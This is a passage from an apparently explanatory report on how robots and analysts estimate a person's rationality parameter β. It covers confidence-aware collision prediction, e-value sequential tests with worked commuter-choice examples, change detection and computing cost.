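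*Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) leaves open how much data is enough and how an algorithm could distinguish misspecification from noise. Bobu suggests that a robot with low confidence in all its objectives could switch to a richer set or ask the person about missing features. But a richer set makes accidental matches more likely, so the robot should collect more varied input when it switches.

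### Updating a safety guarantee

When β falls, a vehicle also has to recalculate where other people might go. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, do this quickly. Their model predicts another driver's steering and acceleration with a bell-shaped distribution and divides its variance by β, which ranges from a chosen minimum to 1. They train a neural network in advance to compute every position the other car could reach within three seconds for any β in this range. Checking for a possible collision then takes 0.0037 seconds on average.

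They tested it on two situations where an existing prediction model performed badly. A simulated car approached a junction at 21 metres per second.

| Other driver | Danger detected with updated β | Danger detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a U-turn from the right-hand lane | 52.5 m before the stop line | 10.5 m before |
| Fails to give way at a stop sign | 47.8 m before the stop line | 5.8 m before |

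The car stopped in time in both situations when β was updated and crashed in both when it was not. Nakamura and Bansal had tuned the minimum β by hand to keep the car safe in these two situations without making it too cautious. The results therefore show that the method can prevent crashes, but not how often it would make a car brake unnecessarily.

They also found that the car's confidence in its predictions recovered more slowly when the minimum β was higher. In their model, an action exactly as predicted multiplies the odds in favour of β = 1 by 33 if the minimum is 0.03, but only by 10 if it is 0.1. The lowest β an analyst includes in a filter therefore affects how long a false alarm lasts.

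### Checking continuously with e-values

To find out why β is low, an analyst can test whether a recorded variable, such as the weather, predicts the residuals. But an ordinary test is designed for a single look at the results. If she runs a 5% test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, her chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising with further tests.

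E-values avoid this problem. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis in a fair game.

In the running example, one commuter cares about both speed (x) and weather (z), while a careless one ignores the weather. The null hypothesis is the model with x alone and β = 1.09. The analyst bets on a model that includes z, and multiplies her money after each choice by

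(probability of the choice in her model) / (probability of the choice under the null hypothesis).

| Morning | Train's probability, x alone | Train's probability, x and z | Multiplier if train | Multiplier if bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train faster, dry | 0.749 | 0.9975 | 1.33 | 0.01 |
| Train faster, wet | 0.749 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.99 |
| Bus faster, dry | 0.251 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.67 |
| Bus faster, wet | 0.251 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 1.33 |

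If the model with x alone is correct, these bets break even on average. In the second row, for instance, the average multiplier is 0.749 × 0.67 + 0.251 × 1.99, which is 1 up to rounding.

The analyst can then check her money as often as she likes. If she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, she could plan to stop there and would have more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. She can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as she reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The general result is Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy, 2022) uses to build its sequential tests. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) goes further, claiming that only methods based on e-values and their sequential extensions are admissible for this kind of checking, meaning that any other valid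 method can be improved on.

If the commuter does care about the weather, the natural logarithm of the analyst's money rises by about 0.21 nats per choice on average, which is the gap in log loss between the two models. Reaching $20 takes a rise of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so the analyst needs about 15 choices.

This is the best case, since the analyst bets on the right variable with exactly the right coefficients. Her bets are also rather extreme, so if the commuter slips once on a morning when x and z agree, the analyst loses 99% of her money, which cancels the gains from about 22 average mornings.

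### The cost of not knowing where to look

An analyst who does not know the coefficients can split her $1 among several bets. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that a weighted average of e-values is still an e-value, so her total remains valid. If she splits the dollar equally among K bets and one of them is right, she needs at most ln K more nats of evidence than if she had put the whole dollar on that bet.

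She also has to allow for not knowing β under the null hypothesis. She can do this safely by dividing by the highest probability that the model with x alone gives to all the choices so far under any β. This lowers the log of the ratio by about half a nat on average, compared with knowing β.

| What the analyst does not know | Nats needed | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | about 15 |
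| β under the null hypothesis, and which of 25 pairs of coefficients is right | 6.7 | about 32 |
| Also which of 20 variables matters | 9.7 | about 47 |
| Also which of 1,000 variables matters, instead of 20 | 13.6 | about 65 |

Searching many variables requires surprisingly little extra evidence, because the amount grows with the logarithm of their number. Noise slows the test more. For a commuter with β = 0.3 who cares equally about speed and weather, even the best bet gains only about 0.011 nats per choice, so reaching $20 takes about 280 choices.

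These bets can also make money when the weather is irrelevant, if the logit rule is wrong. Grünwald and colleagues avoid this problem when the analyst knows the distribution of the variable she is testing, given the other features. She knows it exactly if she randomises the variable herself, for example by tossing a coin to decide which option appears at the top of a screen. Her multiplier is then

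(her model's probability of the choice, given the actual position) / (average of that probability over all positions the coin could have chosen).

If position has no effect on choice, the average multiplier is 1 even if her model of the choices is completely wrong. When position does matter, a bad model only makes her money grow more slowly. Grünwald and colleagues prove that if the choices do follow a logit model, their version of the test will eventually detect any effect. It suits surveys in which the researcher assigns product features at random. For the weather, the analyst would have to estimate the chance of rain from past records, and errors in that estimate could cause extra false alarms.

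As with the tests on a finished record, a rejection cannot show whether the commuter has a preference or a bias.

### Repeats and new contexts

If nobody has recorded the weather, the analyst can schedule repeated choices and bet on how often the two answers agree. The commuter who cares about the weather gives the same answer 75% of the time, while the model with x alone predicts 62%. Even if the analyst knows both figures, she needs about 87 repeated pairs to reach $20. If she repeats the question on one morning in five, that takes more than 400 mornings. A website that asks for dozens of comparisons in one sitting could collect the pairs in a few days, although people may then remember their answers.

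A change of context can tell the two commuters apart much faster. Suppose the station opens a covered walkway, so that every morning is like a dry one. The commuter who cares about the weather will now take the train on 99.75% of mornings when it is faster and 50% of mornings when it is slower. The careless commuter will still take it on 75% and 25% of those mornings. A bet on the first pattern again gains 0.21 nats per choice, so the analyst needs only about 15 mornings, even without a weather record. But before she sees the choices, she has to guess what the walkway will change.

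A robot can create a new context for itself. In the case study where people kept the cup away from their bodies and seemed to be avoiding the laptop, the robot could have asked them to move the laptop and demonstrate again. If they had ignored the laptop's new position, the robot would have learned that the laptop was not the reason for their earlier paths.

### When the person changes

People learn, get tired and change their minds. An ordinary Bayesian filter responds to these changes too slowly, because it gives old choices as much weight as new ones. Suppose the analyst uses the filter to compare β = 3 with β = 0.5, and a commuter takes the train on 95 of the first 100 mornings. The odds in favour of β = 3 are then more than ten trillion to one. If the commuter now becomes careless, with a β of 0.5, it will take about 58 more mornings for the odds to return to even.

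Fisac and colleagues therefore let the belief drift back towards equal probabilities between steps. Nakamura and Bansal do something similar by mixing a small share ε of the starting belief into the current one:

belief before the next choice = (1 − ε) × current belief + ε × starting belief.

With ε = 2%, the filter in the example typically detects the change after about seven mornings instead of 58. But two bus rides within three mornings are now enough to make β = 0.5 the more likely value. A commuter whose β is still 3 will do this about four times in 1,000 mornings. A smaller ε would make these false alarms rarer but delay detection.

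The e-value has a similar weakness. While the commuter ignores the weather, the analyst's bets on the weather lose about 0.54 nats per morning. If the commuter starts to mind the rain after 100 mornings, the analyst will need more than 250 further mornings to recover her losses.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) cites two methods for detecting changes, e-detectors and backward confidence sequences. In a simple e-detector, the analyst starts a new $1 bet every morning, keeps the old ones running, and raises an alarm when their total value reaches a threshold c. She adds only $1 a morning, and the bets make no money on average while the model is correct, so a false alarm takes at least c mornings on average. With c = 1,000, that is at least 1,000 mornings, while she will detect the commuter's new dislike of rain after about 30.

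This guarantee differs from the earlier 5% one. An analyst who monitors someone indefinitely for changes will eventually get a false alarm, so she should decide how often she can tolerate one. She should also check a new alarm against later choices before changing the model.

### Computing cost and the choice of threshold

Updating a belief about β takes very little computing. Predicting where people will go takes more, because the number of operations grows with the product of the numbers of time steps, β values, possible goals and possible actions. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) notes that robots in earlier demonstrations had to move slowly and dealt with at most two people.

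They solve this by simulating many possible futures at once on a graphics processor. Each simulation draws a goal and a β from the robot's current belief, then draws the person's steps one at a time. This was about 300 times as fast as equivalent methods on an ordinary processor and produced 125 predictions per second. To save time, the robot updates its belief about β only when it observes a real step, not within simulated futures.

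Betting on 20 variables, with 25 pairs of coefficients for each, takes only 500 multiplications per choice, so e-values are easy to compute for single choices. For sequential choices, the analyst can calculate the long-run values Q in advance if the environment stays the same, but has to recalculate them when a road closes or a bus line opens.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian IRL methods still require the designer to specify β. In its experiments with simulated people, whose behaviour ranged from random to optimal, slightly underestimating β seemed better than overestimating it. Favouring low values also makes sense for a robot near people, since a false alarm leads to a detour while a missed one could cause a collision. An analyst judging whether someone is careless has less reason to favour them, because an underestimate would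 make the person look more careless than they are.
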